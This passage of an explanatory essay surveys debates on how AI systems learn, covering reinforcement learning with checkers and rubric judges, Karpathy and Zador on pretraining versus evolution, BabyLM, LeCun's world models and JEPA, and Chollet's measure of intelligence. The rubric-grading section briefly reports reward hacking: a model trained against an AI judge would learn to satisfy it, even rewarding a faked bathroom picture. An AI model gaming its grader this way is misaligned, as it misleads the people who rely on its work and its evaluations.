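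OpenAI's manuscripts allow a comparison within one field, since a program can check whether a proof is correct but not whether it is clear. Infobae reports that Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop. Another mathematician's colleague could not understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. Vedomosti's *FT* (2026), relaying a Financial Times article, quotes a number theorist who doubts that anyone understands an OpenAI proof that bears directly on his work. These complaints are what one would expect if skill at producing valid proofs had improved faster than skill at explaining them. But OpenAI describes the manuscripts as raw research data, so it may not have tried much to make them readable.

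Developers can extend the method by replacing the checker with a model that judges answers. One way is for an expert to write a rubric listing what earns or loses points. For a medical question, an answer might gain three points for telling the patient to seek urgent care, gain two for asking about other medicines, and lose four for recommending a dangerous dose. The judging model decides which items apply, and the total becomes the reward in the same GRPO formula. Developers can also ask a model to compare whole answers, or train one to predict which answer people would prefer.

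A rubric gives partial credit, so its score can carry more information than a pass or a fail. A score from 0 to 10 has eleven possible values, so it can carry up to 3.5 bits. But a model trained on these scores learns to satisfy the judge. For example, the Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge on freelance projects, and training against it would have rewarded the faked picture of a bathroom.

Human experts are harder to fool, but they are slow. Adamczewski and Bloom describe a mathematics contest for AI systems in which 30 referees reviewed 39 submissions. The organisers must repeat this work for every new system. Reinforcement learning normally needs judgements on many thousands of attempts.

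Grading with a rubric closely matches Silver and Sutton's cake example, because the judge rates the recipe without anyone baking the cake. In some fields a developer could wait for the real outcome, such as whether a patient recovered or a product sold, but those outcomes arrive late and depend on many things besides the model's answer.

### Which of Sutton's objections survive

Sutton's argument that language models have no goal and no ground truth does not hold during this kind of training, because the developer sets a goal and a checker tests whether the model has reached it. But the mathematics results are roughly what he and Silver predicted would happen once systems generated and tested their own data, so they are stronger evidence against relying on imitation alone than against Sutton's position.

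Sutton's objection that people have to decide what the system practises is still largely right, though perhaps less so than before. According to Infobae, several mathematicians suspected that the model itself had posed some of the problems in OpenAI's October release, because they were very specific or went against what experts believed. OpenAI did not answer Scientific American's question about this. If the mathematicians are right, the model was doing something like setting its own subtasks, as Sutton wants OaK to do, but only in a subject where a program can grade the result. In other subjects, developers still have to prepare the practice in advance, which is also Patel's complaint.

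The method does not enable a model to learn after release. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge worked with Claude for about six weeks and wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The work ran to more than 250,000 pages. If Claude's weights stayed fixed throughout, whatever it worked out would remain only in the files, unless Anthropic later trained a model on them.

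## Can pretraining on human text replace what evolution gave animals?

A zebra can run after its mother within minutes of birth. It has had no time to learn how, so evolution must have built much of that ability into its brain. But a neural network normally starts with random weights. Patel and Sutton's dispute over whether text is a useful starting point therefore raises the broader question of whether pretraining can give a network what evolution gave the zebra.

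### Karpathy's ghosts

Andrej Karpathy, who worked at OpenAI in its early years, thinks pretraining is a poor substitute for evolution but good enough to be useful. In *Animals vs Ghosts*, his October 2025 response to Sutton's interview, he calls it "our crappy evolution". He argues that a model's billions of parameters need a rich training signal to move them away from their random starting values. Nobody is going to rerun evolution to provide that signal, but internet documents can provide it, and reinforcement learning can follow.

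Karpathy calls a system pretrained on human text a ghost because it imitates what people have written. He considers ghosts a different kind of intelligence from animals, though he thinks developers might make them more like animals over time.

In Patel's *AGI is still a decade away*, an interview from the same month, Karpathy recalls an early OpenAI project to train an agent, without pretraining, to operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse. The project was too early, because random key presses almost never earned a reward. Developers now start with a pretrained language model when they train such agents.

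Patel objected that evolution gives an animal an algorithm for finding knowledge, whereas pretraining gives a model the knowledge itself. Karpathy replied that during pretraining a model picks up facts and also develops internal procedures for solving problems and learning in context.

Andrej Karpathy suspects that the facts a model learns in pretraining sometimes hinder it. While writing nanochat, a simple program for building a ChatGPT-like system, he used his own routine to coordinate eight processors. The coding models he tried kept suggesting the standard routine, which is common on the internet. He wants researchers to remove much of a model's knowledge and keep what he calls the cognitive core.

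### How much a genome can hold

A genome is too small to hold anything like a model's knowledge. Each position in DNA has one of four bases, so a base pair carries 2 bits. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs and can hold 6 billion bits, or 0.75 gigabytes. (Patel's figure in the interview was three gigabytes, which would be correct only if each base pair carried a full byte.)

*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a child hears 2 to 7 million words a year, and fewer than 100 million by the age of 13. Patel notes that Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens. At three-quarters of a word per token, that is about 11 trillion words, more than 100,000 times as many as a child hears by 13.

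The table converts these quantities to gigabytes, assuming six bytes for each written word.

| Quantity | Calculation | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Human genome | 3 billion base pairs × 2 bits | 0.75 GB |
| Words a child hears by 13, written out | 100 million words × 6 bytes | 0.6 GB |
| Weights of the Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters | 70 billion × 2 bytes | 140 GB |
| Llama 3's training text | 11 trillion words × 6 bytes | 66,000 GB |
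| A full list of the connections in a human brain | 100 trillion connections × 37 bits | 460,000 GB |

If the genome stored nothing else, it could hold roughly the words that one child hears. Comparing sizes doesn't show how useful the information is. The word count also leaves out everything a child sees, which is central to LeCun's case for world models.

### Rules for wiring a brain

The last row of the table comes from *A critique of pure learning*, by the neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019). Zador calculates that it takes about 37 bits to pick out one neuron among 100 billion, and that a list of every connection would be about 600,000 times larger than the genome. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections, so its genome could specify each one. A mammal's genome is too small to list every connection, so it has to contain rules for wiring the brain instead.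 A simple rule, such as connecting each neuron to its four nearest neighbours, could wire a network of any size.

Inherited facts would also be of limited use in a changing environment. Zador gives the example of a fruit-eating animal, which might inherit a tendency to look for trees but has to learn where the local fruit grows. Similarly, when a young rat first leaves the nest, its brain begins to form a map of its surroundings, but the rat has to learn what goes on the map.

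This partly supports Patel's view that evolution supplies an algorithm. But Zador thinks wiring rules also produce much innate behaviour, and he rejects the idea that an animal's brain is a blank slate with a general-purpose learning algorithm. For example, deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig their own species' kind of burrow.

Zador describes two nested loops, in which evolution adjusts the wiring rules over generations and learning adjusts the connections within one lifetime. Training an artificial network has to do both jobs, so he suggests that "supervised evolution" is as good a name for it as "supervised learning". On this account, comparing a child's 100 million words with Llama 3's training text is somewhat unfair, because the child also benefits from the experience of quadrillions of ancestors and other animals, though only from what fit into the genome.

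Pretraining also has something like the two loops. Patel points out that it produces in-context learning, much as evolution produced the ability to learn during a lifetime. But the model's weights can store nearly 200 times as much information as the genome. Zador thinks the genome's small size may be an advantage, because it favours general wiring rules that work in many situations. A model with more capacity can memorise instead of learning general rules.

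Shuvaev, Lachi, Zador and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*. They trained a small network, standing in for the genome, to generate the weights of a larger one that recognised handwritten digits. The larger network had about 322 times as many parameters. With the generated weights, it was 94% accurate before any further training, compared with about 98% for a fully trained network. In a harder task with photographs, compressing the weights 92-fold gave 76% accuracy before further training, compared with 89% after full training.

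The compressed networks started ahead but did not learn faster. Starting from digits even slowed learning slightly when the researchers switched to pictures of clothing. Moving from photographs to house numbers worked better. When the researchers carried over only the first layers, the compressed versions helped more than exact copies. These were small image networks, and the researchers selected them for initial skill, not for fast learning. Still, the results suggest that compressing what a network has learned is not enough to make it learn better.

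### What Sutton's squirrel inherits

Sutton would start with the intelligence people share with squirrels, and he told Patel that language is "just a small veneer on the surface". Zador similarly argued in 2019 that the gap between a mouse and a person might be much smaller than the gap between the AI of the time and a mouse.

However, they explain the animal's abilities differently. Sutton says a squirrel learns about the world by acting in it, without a teacher. Zador also cites squirrels, but as evidence of innate wiring, because they can jump from tree to tree within months of birth. Karpathy makes a similar point against Sutton. He says a single algorithm that learned everything from scratch would be wonderful, but animals don't work that way because evolution has already given them much of their ability.

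If Zador and Karpathy are right, a system would need a rich inheritance as well as a good learning algorithm to start where a squirrel does. Sutton's alternative is to start each new system from a copy of what an earlier one has learned. He expects this copying to matter much more than learning from people. Animals cannot pass on what they learn this way, because the connections a squirrel forms during its life are lost when it dies. Copying would save later systems from starting from nothing, but the first system would still have to.

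### The argument from mathematics and programming

Sutskever told Patel that pretraining is an attempt to do what both evolution and childhood do for people, though he thinks it differs greatly from both. He accepts that inheritance explains a lot about skills that are old in evolutionary terms. He recalls that at five he could recognise cars well enough to drive, although a child of that age spends most of the time at home and sees little variety. Since vision is hundreds of millions of years old, evolution could have given children a strong head start. The same could be true of movement. Robots can become dexterous with enough practice in simulation, but Sutskever thinks it would be very hard for one to learn a new physical skill in the real world as quickly as a person does.

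Mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared people for them specifically. Sutskever argues that if people still learn them reliably and from few examples, their advantage is probably not a complicated set of inherited expectations. People may "have just better machine learning, period". He first included language in this argument but then emphasized mathematics and coding, which are stronger examples because people have been speaking for far longer.

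One reply is that evolution selected general abilities that people later put to new uses. The abilities to plan a hunt, track quantities and follow rules could all help with algebra. Zador's account of the brain gives this some support. The visual and auditory parts of the cortex have quite similar wiring, which suggests that one basic circuit serves many tasks.

Mathematics and programming are also a biased sample of new skills. People designed mathematical notation and programming languages for human minds, and teachers have had generations to work out how to explain them. Even so, many students need years of school to learn a modest amount of algebra.

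The reply weakens Sutskever's inference that the advantage is something simple, but it does not show that models already have that advantage. If evolution selected a general ability to learn, that ability may be what he says models lack. How hard it would be to reproduce depends on how much inherited structure it needs. A small company might discover a short learning principle, but hundreds of megabytes of useful wiring rules would be much harder to find without a search resembling evolution.

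### Language models trained on child-sized text

The BabyLM challenge tests how much a network can learn from roughly as many words as a child hears. In the first contest, in 2023, teams trained models on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. Just over half of the text was transcribed or scripted speech, and film and television subtitles were the largest source. The tests covered grammar and language understanding.

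On the contest's tests, the best models beat Llama 2, which had trained on trillions of words. These models used LTG-BERT, an architecture that combined several recent improvements to the transformer. Many teams tried giving their models easier material first, as a parent or teacher might, but this mostly didn't help.

A network can learn much of English grammar from about as much language as a child encounters, even though it has no evolved capacity for language. This weakens the case that people need such a capacity to learn grammar from so little input. But researchers had spent years improving the network's architecture, which is a little like how evolution shaped brains over generations.

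The comparison with a child is also generous to the models. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) notes that the standard tracks allow ten passes through the text and set no limit on computing power. A model could therefore process a billion words in all. A child might replay some memories, as Warstadt and colleagues point out, but probably not so systematically. A 13-year-old can also do many things that the contest did not test, such as learning a new game from its rules. The organisers wanted harder tests for later rounds.

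Later contests let teams add images or interaction, which might explain part of a child's advantage. According to *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026), no entry in the interaction track beat the models in the main text track, and no multimodal entry beat the organisers' baselines. There were too few entries to keep the tracks separate.

*Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025) describes one attempt, which trained small models on dialogue and then used reinforcement learning. The best model scored 56% on a grammar test, compared with 72% for the baseline and 50% for guessing. But the models improved at keeping track of people and objects in a text, with a top score of 36% against 28% for the baseline. These experiments test Sutton's view only weakly, because the models had no lasting goals and no world to act in beyond the conversation.

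### Whether to keep, shrink or drop the text

Karpathy's argument implies that developers should keep pretraining and add learning from experience to it. His essay suggests that language models, which he calls ghosts, may be to animals as planes are to birds, so they could work well without copying nature. Zador uses the same comparison to argue the opposite. He points out that a plane cannot dive into the water to catch a fish, and he thinks people want AI to have abilities so close to their own that only a machine structured like a brain could have them. In 2019 he wrote that artificial networks could not approach a four-year-old's language or reasoning, but language models have since gone far beyond that level without being wired like a brain.

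Shrinking a model to Karpathy's cognitive core would fit Zador's idea that a tight limit favours general rules. But a model learns its facts and its problem-solving procedures from the same documents, so removing the facts may damage the procedures. Researchers could test a proposed core by giving it and a full-sized model the same textbook on an unfamiliar subject, then comparing how much practice each needs to use what it read.

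Sutton and Javed told Sequoia Capital that they would drop human text as the main source of knowledge. Their agents would have to solve the problem that made Karpathy's early web agent fail. The BabyLM results suggest a compromise, in which an agent learns basic language from a hundred million words and gains most of its knowledge by acting.

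## LeCun's case for world models

Yann LeCun also wants to replace text as the main source of an AI system's knowledge, but mostly with video. LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, left Meta in late 2025 to found AMI Labs. He wants machines to learn a world model and use it to predict the results of an action before they take it. Sutton's agent has a similar model but learns what to do mainly from reward, whereas LeCun's would mainly plan and use reinforcement learning as little as possible.

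LeCun has three main arguments against the present approach. He thinks that errors accumulate in generated text, that text carries too little information about the world, and that the method behind language models fails on video.

### Errors in generated text

LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at the University of Washington, called language models "doomed". He supposed that every token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. The chance that an answer of n tokens is correct is then:

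P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

The arithmetic is the same as for an agent's steps. With e = 0.01, the chance of a correct answer is about 37% for 100 tokens and 0.004% for 1,000. To get 10,000-token answers right 90% of the time, a model would have to average no more than one fatal mistake in about 95,000 tokens. LeCun concluded that nobody could fix this without a major redesign.

It also has the same weakness, since it treats every error as permanent. Suppose instead that a model has a 1% chance of going wrong at each token and, once wrong, a 10% chance of recovering at each later token. The chance that it is on track settles at 0.1/(0.1 + 0.01), or 91%, and is the same after 10,000 tokens as after 100. Each token's chance of success now depends on what the model has already written, so multiplying the tokens' separate chances no longer gives the chance that the model is on track.

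LeCun could say that e includes only the mistakes a model cannot repair. The formula would then be easier to defend, but to support his conclusion he would need to estimate the rate of such mistakes, and he does not give an estimate in the lecture.

Tokens also differ in importance. In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) cite a measurement that only about 9% of the tokens in natural text depend strongly on distant context. They propose one error rate for these key tokens and a much lower one for the rest. Suppose an answer of 1,000 tokens has 90 key tokens with an error rate of 1%, and the other 910 have an error rate of 0.001%. The whole answer will be correct about 40% of the time, compared with 0.004% if every token had an error rate of 1%. They also expect the number of key tokens to grow more slowly than the length of the text. They describe their account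 as a synthesis of other people's results, and they have not yet measured all its quantities on a single benchmark.

*The Architecture of Errors* (2026) argues that failures depend much more on how many pieces of evidence a model has to combine than on length. When a question needed only one fact, most models did well with texts of up to 4,000 tokens. But in a multiplication test, accuracy fell from 59% with three-digit numbers to 4% with four-digit numbers. A constant error rate per step could produce that drop only if the four-digit problem had about six times as many steps, but long multiplication needs only 16 single-digit products for four-digit numbers, compared with 9 for three-digit numbers. LeCun's formula therefore predicts too many failures on some tasks and too few on others.

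Language models have since helped produce very long correct work, such as the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, though a program could check that proof for errors. The argument is still a reasonable warning about long tasks on which a model has no reliable way to find its mistakes.

### What a four-year-old has seen

LeCun's second argument compares a language model's training text with what a child sees. He estimates that children are awake for 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds, in their first four years. In 2024 he assumed that the two optic nerves together have 2 million fibres and that each carries 10 bytes a second. In a more recent interview, Gamble's *AI for the Real World*, he used one byte a second per fibre. He has also raised his estimate of the amount of training text.

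| | 2024 lecture | More recent version |
|---|---|---|
| Waking time | 57.6 million seconds | 57.6 million seconds |
| Optic nerve fibres | 2 million | 2 million |
| Data per fibre | 10 bytes a second | 1 byte a second |
| Child's visual data | 1.15 × 10^15 bytes | 1.15 × 10^14 bytes |
| Language model's text | 2 × 10^13 bytes | about 10^14 bytes |
| Child's data compared with the model's | about 50 times as much | about the same |

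The lower figure for the child is better supported. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites an estimate that the million output cells of a human retina send roughly 10 million bits a second, which is 10 bits, or 1.25 bytes, per cell. But with the lower figure, the child no longer has more data than the model. According to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026), LeCun said at a conference in July 2026 that the two amounts were equal.

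Raw visual data is also highly redundant. A child's view of a bedroom hardly changes from one moment to the next, so most of the bytes repeat what came before. Nobody knows how much would remain without the repetition, but it could be a very small share. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* cites an estimate that people's senses take in about a billion bits a second while their behaviour expresses about 10. At 10 bits a second, four years of waking life would come to 72 megabytes, less than a millionth of LeCun's figure.

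The 10-bit figure is contested. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that it measures how quickly people settle the outcome of a task, such as which key to press next. It would be a poor substitute for LeCun's figure because it does not measure how much people learn by looking. Still, the gap between the two figures shows that a count of bytes at the eye reveals little about learning.

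A defender of LeCun could answer that repetition helps, because a system that learns by prediction needs regularities and could learn nothing from pure noise, however much of it there was. But if regularities are what matter, the number of bytes alone doesn't support his case, since text is full of regularities that people have noticed and written down.

Children who are blind from birth are another difficulty for the argument, because they learn to speak and reason without most of the data LeCun counts. According to one of the older estimates in the same source, touch carries a tenth as much data as vision, and hearing carries a hundredth. These children also handle objects and move around, so their example does not show that text alone is enough.

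The argument applies only to models trained on text alone. Many large models now also take in images, audio and video, so the more important question is how a system should learn from these inputs.

### Why LeCun gave up on predicting pixels

LeCun spent about ten years trying to train networks to predict the next frames of a video, and he says he essentially failed. His explanation for the failure is the strongest of his three arguments.

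A language model can give a probability to every possible next token because its vocabulary is finite. Video has far too many possible next frames for this. Even a small colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has so many possible versions that their number is more than 360,000 digits long. Most of the detail is also unpredictable. LeCun gives the example of a pen balanced upright on someone's hand. Anyone can predict that it will fall when the person lets go, but not in which direction. A network that must predict a single image and is penalised for every wrong pixel does best by predicting an average of all the directions, which is a blur.

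In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation with a Google executive, LeCun compares his alternative to science. The ideal gas law predicts pressure from temperature and volume, and it works because it ignores the positions of individual molecules, which nobody could measure in full. LeCun wants a network to find descriptions like this for itself and use them to make predictions.

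The argument works well against a network that must list every outcome or average them. It is weaker against current video generators, which produce one plausible outcome at a time. They can show the pen falling to the left in sharp detail, and to the right on the next attempt. LeCun objects that they invent the details. Inventing them may waste computing power, but it doesn't harm a plan if the details don't matter and the model gets the rest right.

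### The agent LeCun designed in 2022

Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) describes LeCun's alternative, an agent with six modules.

| Module | What it does |
|---|---|
| Configurator | Prepares the other modules for the task |
| Perception | Estimates the present state of the world from the sensors |
| World model | Fills in what the sensors miss and predicts what will follow from an action |
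| Cost | Scores how undesirable a state is |
| Actor | Looks for the actions with the lowest predicted cost |
| Short-term memory | Stores present and predicted states with their costs |

One part of the cost module is fixed by design and covers costs such as damage to the agent. The other part, the critic, learns to predict future costs, so it resembles a value function with the sign reversed.

The agent would plan at several levels. In LeCun's example, a person at New York University wants to get to Paris. At the highest level, the person works out that they must reach an airport. This becomes the goal at the next level, where they decide to take a taxi. At a lower level, they plan how to get down to the street. Higher-level plans cover more time in less detail, since nobody could plan a trip to Paris as a series of muscle movements.

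Meta AI acknowledged that much of the design was unfinished, including how to train the critic and build the configurator. LeCun's later papers with colleagues have dealt mainly with the world model.

### How a JEPA learns

LeCun's method for training the world model is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. With video, it works as follows:

1. A network called the encoder turns a segment of video, x, into a list of numbers, s_x. This list is an embedding.
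2. An encoder also turns the next segment, y, into an embedding, s_y.
3. A second network, the predictor, receives s_x and produces a guess, ŝ_y. If the system is learning about actions, the predictor also receives the action taken.
4. The loss is the squared distance between the guess and the real embedding, ‖ŝ_y − s_y‖².
5. Training adjusts the networks to reduce this loss.

The loss doesn't compare pixels, so the encoder can leave out unpredictable details, such as the movement of leaves beside a road. When something uncertain does matter, the predictor can take an extra input, z. Different values of z give different possible futures, such as the pen falling left or right.

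The encoder could leave out everything. If it turns every image into the same embedding, say (0, 0), the predictor can always output (0, 0) and the loss will be zero, even though the system has learned nothing. Researchers call this collapse. In a partial collapse, the embeddings still differ but use only a few of the available dimensions.

One common remedy is a target network, a second copy of the encoder that produces s_y. Training doesn't adjust this copy directly. After each step, its weights move slightly towards the main encoder's, for example to an average weighted 99% to their old values and 1% to the main encoder's. The main encoder therefore has to match a target that it cannot immediately change to make its task easier. This often works, but a constant embedding would still give a loss of zero. *LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) compares the search for such safeguards to a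 game of Whac-A-Mole.

LeJEPA replaces these safeguards with a regularizer, an extra term in the loss that penalises collapsed embeddings. This term pushes the embeddings to spread out like an isotropic Gaussian, a bell curve with the same width in every direction. Balestriero and LeCun prove, under certain assumptions, that this distribution minimises the expected error on later tasks that use the embeddings.

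The shape of a distribution with hundreds of dimensions is hard to check, so the program picks random directions, projects the embeddings onto each one, and measures how far the result is from a bell curve. Collapsed embeddings would form a single spike in every direction and receive a large penalty. The method takes about 50 lines of code and has one setting to tune.

A simple classifier trained on LeJEPA's embeddings correctly labelled 79% of the images in ImageNet, a standard test. LeCun's 2024 lecture gives 86.5% for DINOv2, an earlier image model trained on far more images. LeJEPA's main advance is simpler and more stable training.

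### Planning by trying out actions

In *LeWorldModel* (2026), Maes, Le Lidec, LeCun and colleagues used this regularizer to train a small world model directly from images. The model has 15 million parameters and trains in a few hours on one graphics processor.

To plan, the system encodes the present image and an image of the goal. It generates 300 random sequences of actions, and the predictor computes the final embedding each would lead to. The system keeps the 30 sequences whose embeddings are closest to the goal's, generates 300 new sequences similar to those, and repeats the process up to 30 times. It can compare up to 9,000 plans in less than a second before it acts. After carrying out the best plan, it takes a new image and plans again.

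The system's errors grow as it predicts further ahead, because each prediction starts from the previous one. LeCun attributes the same problem to language models. Maes and colleagues deal with it by having their system observe the world again before the errors become too large. A language model gets a similar correction when it runs its code and reads the error message. LeCun's first argument therefore gives little reason to prefer one approach over the other, though his agent has the advantage of comparing many plans before it acts.

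The world model's weights stay fixed while it plans. A JEPA can adapt its plan to a new situation without learning anything lasting from it, so it does not by itself provide the continual learning that Patel and Sutton want.

### Results from V-JEPA 2 and LeWorldModel

V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in June 2025, is the best-known large JEPA. It trained on more than a million hours of internet video by predicting the embeddings of hidden parts of the footage. According to *World Models* (2026), a survey, it scored 77.3% on a test of recognising movements in short videos. In kitchen videos, its top five guesses for the next action included the right one about 40% of the time.

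The researchers then trained a version to predict the effects of actions, using less than 62 hours of video from robot arms. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) reports that this version could grasp and move objects in places where it had never trained, without rewards or training on the particular task. But people had to give it the intermediate goals. It lacked the upper levels of LeCun's design, which would have worked out those goals.

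V-JEPA 2 supports LeCun's claim that a system can learn useful physics by watching, since it needed so little robot data afterwards. It does not yet show that such a system learns as efficiently as a child, because its million hours of training video is more than 60 times as long as a four-year-old has been awake.

LeWorldModel has so far worked only in simulation. Maes and colleagues tested it on four tasks, with 10,000 to 20,000 recorded episodes for each. They compared it with PLDM, another JEPA that learns from images alone, and DINO-WM, which takes its embeddings from DINOv2.

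| Task | How LeWorldModel did |
|---|---|
| Push a T-shaped block into position | Beat both, with a success rate 18% higher than PLDM's |
| Move a two-jointed arm to a target position | Beat both |
| Pick up a cube with a robot arm and place it | Slightly behind DINO-WM |
| Move a dot through a door into another room | Behind both |

The last task is the simplest, and the researchers suspect that the regularizer forces the embeddings to spread across many dimensions when the task has only a few. LeWorldModel planned up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM, mainly because it encodes an image with about 200 times fewer tokens.

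The researchers also tested whether the model had learned any physics. The model's prediction error rose sharply when an object suddenly jumped to a new place. A colour change had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. Detecting such jumps is a simple version of the common sense LeCun wants, and he said in July that AMI Labs' models can also detect impossible events in video.

The tests were short, and none came close to planning a trip to Paris. In at least three of the four tasks, the goal was a state that the recorded data reached 25 time steps later, so it was certain to be possible and close. Maes and colleagues list short planning horizons as a limitation, along with the need for varied data and for records of which action was taken.

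Progress since then looks gradual. *UniJEPA* (August 2026) reports planning success rates of 75.8% for its own model, 74.6% for DINO-WM, 71.2% for V-JEPA 2 and 68.9% for LeWorldModel. Its comparison needs some caution because it puts LeWorldModel at only four times the speed of DINO-WM.

### World models that generate pixels, and world models inside language models

Other companies build world models that do what LeCun advises against. *From language models to world models* (Chatellier, 2026), an overview of the field, describes Google DeepMind's Genie 2, which generates a video game that responds to the player's actions for up to two minutes. Its successor, Genie 3, generates worlds that users can explore in real time. NVIDIA's Cosmos and Wayve's GAIA-2 generate simulated environments in which developers train robots and self-driving cars.

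These systems are counterexamples to LeCun's broadest claim, made in July 2026, that "the very idea of a generative model does not work in the real world". Agents have also learned games such as Minecraft with fewer real attempts by practising inside generated versions of them, as Maes and colleagues acknowledge. But Chatellier notes that Genie 2 cannot sustain a full game and that OpenAI's video generator Sora gets some physics wrong. The evidence supports a narrower claim, that predicting embeddings takes less computation than generating pixels and may be better for planning.

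There is also evidence that language models form world models of their own. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without telling it the rules or showing it a board. They could read the position of the pieces from the network's internal activity. When they changed that activity to represent a different position, the model's predicted moves changed to suit it. Maes and colleagues use a similar method to show that LeWorldModel tracks the position of a block.

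The Othello experiment shows that predicting tokens can produce a world model, but not that it will produce a good model of the physical world. An Othello board has only 64 squares and every move is in the training data, whereas most of what happens in a kitchen never appears in text. Researchers have also combined the two approaches by connecting V-JEPA 2's encoder to a language model, which then answers questions about videos.

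### What LeCun said language models could not do

In his 2024 lecture, LeCun listed things that language models were not good for, and most of that list now looks wrong. He was partly describing the models of the time, but he also said that they could not be made factual and that their faults could not be fixed without a major redesign.

| LeCun's view in January 2024 | Systems built on language models by late 2026 |
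|---|---|
| Not good at reasoning or mathematics | Solved open problems and helped prove the Riemann hypothesis |
| Not good at using tools such as search engines and calculators | Routinely search the web and write and run programs |
| Cannot plan | Built an operating system over eight days, by Anthropic's account |
| Cannot be made factual | Still make mistakes, though Mollick no longer found simple invented facts in Fable 5.2 |
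| Do not know how the physical world works | Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on a simulated two-arm robot, by Anthropic's account |

LeCun and Manyika discuss systems that write many answers and use another network to choose the best. LeCun's best defence is that these systems are no longer pure language models. He calls their method a very primitive form of search, and thinks a machine should search among embeddings rather than sentences. He also regards written chains of reasoning as a very inefficient substitute for real reasoning.

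But these systems still write one token at a time. Developers improved them with reinforcement learning, tools and longer reasoning while keeping the design that LeCun called doomed. If those additions count as the major redesign, his claim was correct but is a weak objection to current methods, which already include them. Otherwise, his claim was wrong about mathematics and tools.

LeCun now makes an exception for programming and mathematics. He told Gamble that models do well in both because manipulating symbols is a large part of the reasoning. This is plausible, and in 2024 he had already listed help with code as a strength. But he had listed mathematics as a weakness, so he did not predict the success in mathematics that he now explains.

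He also argues that experts can never write answers to every possible question, so a model will seem brilliant until someone asks a version of a question it has not seen, and then it "suddenly looks totally stupid". This argument is close to Marcus's view, and it fits the uneven results on freelance projects better than it fits the solutions to open problems.

LeCun's claims about the physical world have held up best. In 2024 he pointed out that a ten-year-old can learn to clear the table and load the dishwasher in minutes, and a seventeen-year-old can learn to drive in 20 hours. In July 2026 he could still say that nobody had a domestic robot that matched the child or a car that could drive itself anywhere.

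### His claims and predictions in 2026

LeCun has not become more cautious. He told an audience in April that language models are "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world", according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). In July he called them essentially useless for video and industrial sensor data. Fable 5.2's reported robot score is evidence that "completely" is too strong, although the score came from a simulation, which is much more orderly than a factory.

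He also told Gamble that language models are completely incapable of predicting the consequences of their actions. That is too strong, at least for software, because a current model can often predict what a short program will print. The claim is more plausible for physical actions, where the result may depend on friction or weight that nobody has described in words.

LeCun has no doubt that machines will eventually match people in every field. He avoids the term AGI because he thinks human intelligence is itself specialised. Even a cheap gadget can beat people at chess, for example. He made his most definite forecast in the Brown lecture, where he said that within five years (by April 2031), at the very best, researchers might be convinced they were on a good path to human-level intelligence, but would not have reached it. He added that the task is almost certainly harder than people think.

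The first half of LeCun's forecast is hard to check, because researchers can be convinced of a path that later fails. The second half is easier, since it would be wrong if any system reached human-level intelligence before April 2031. If that system were built mainly on a language model, his diagnosis would be wrong too. A robot that could clear an unfamiliar table after one demonstration would be an earlier sign, but what it showed about his diagnosis would depend heavily on whether it planned with a JEPA, a video generator or a language model.

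## Chollet's measure of learning efficiency and the ARC tests

François Chollet, like LeCun, thinks that people learn new things from far less practice than machines need. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns, and he designed the ARC tests to measure it. Language models that reason before they answer have reached high scores on all three versions, so his critique is easier to check against results than most other critiques.

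### Skill in proportion to preparation

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet, then at Google, argues that skill alone is a poor measure of intelligence, because enough training data or built-in knowledge can give a program almost any level of skill at one task. A person who plays chess well is probably intelligent, because nobody is born knowing chess and the player must have used a general ability to learn it. A chess program's skill, however, mostly reflects the intelligence of the people who made it.

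Chollet therefore defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency. For a single task, his formula simplifies to:

intelligence = skill × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)

Priors are the task-relevant knowledge a system starts with. Experience is the relevant new information it receives during practice. Generalization difficulty is how far a good solution differs from the simplest one that would have worked during practice. It is zero if that simplest solution also works in the test. The full formula averages over many tasks and many possible courses of practice.

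Chollet measures these quantities by the length of computer programs. If the shortest program that solves a task is 1,000 bits long, and a system's starting knowledge leaves 900 bits to be found, the system's priors for that task are 0.1.

Suppose two systems both start with priors of 0.1 and reach a skill of 0.9 on a task with a generalization difficulty of 0.5. The first needs experience of 0.2 and the second needs 0.8. The first scores 0.45/0.3, or 1.5, and the second scores 0.45/0.9, or 0.5. The first is therefore three times as intelligent on this task, although both reach the same skill.

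Nobody can calculate these values for real systems, because no general method finds the shortest program for a task. In practice, Chollet recommends comparing systems with similar priors by how much practice each needs to reach the same level of skill.

His formula penalises prior knowledge mainly when it is relevant to the task. He does not count inherited strategies for learning against people, because he regards them as part of intelligence. Training on a wide range of text would therefore barely lower a language model's score on an abstract puzzle, but training on thousands of similar puzzles would lower it much more.

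*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that intelligence consists only of efficient learning. Chollet does not claim that it does. He writes that other definitions may be valid and that he wants one that helps researchers make progress.

### A puzzle from ARC-AGI-1

Chollet published his first test, now called ARC-AGI-1, with the 2019 paper. A typical puzzle shows three or four pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid and draw the result cell by cell.

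In one of Chollet's examples, a red shape moves towards a blue shape until they touch. The table shows a simplified version on a single row of ten cells.

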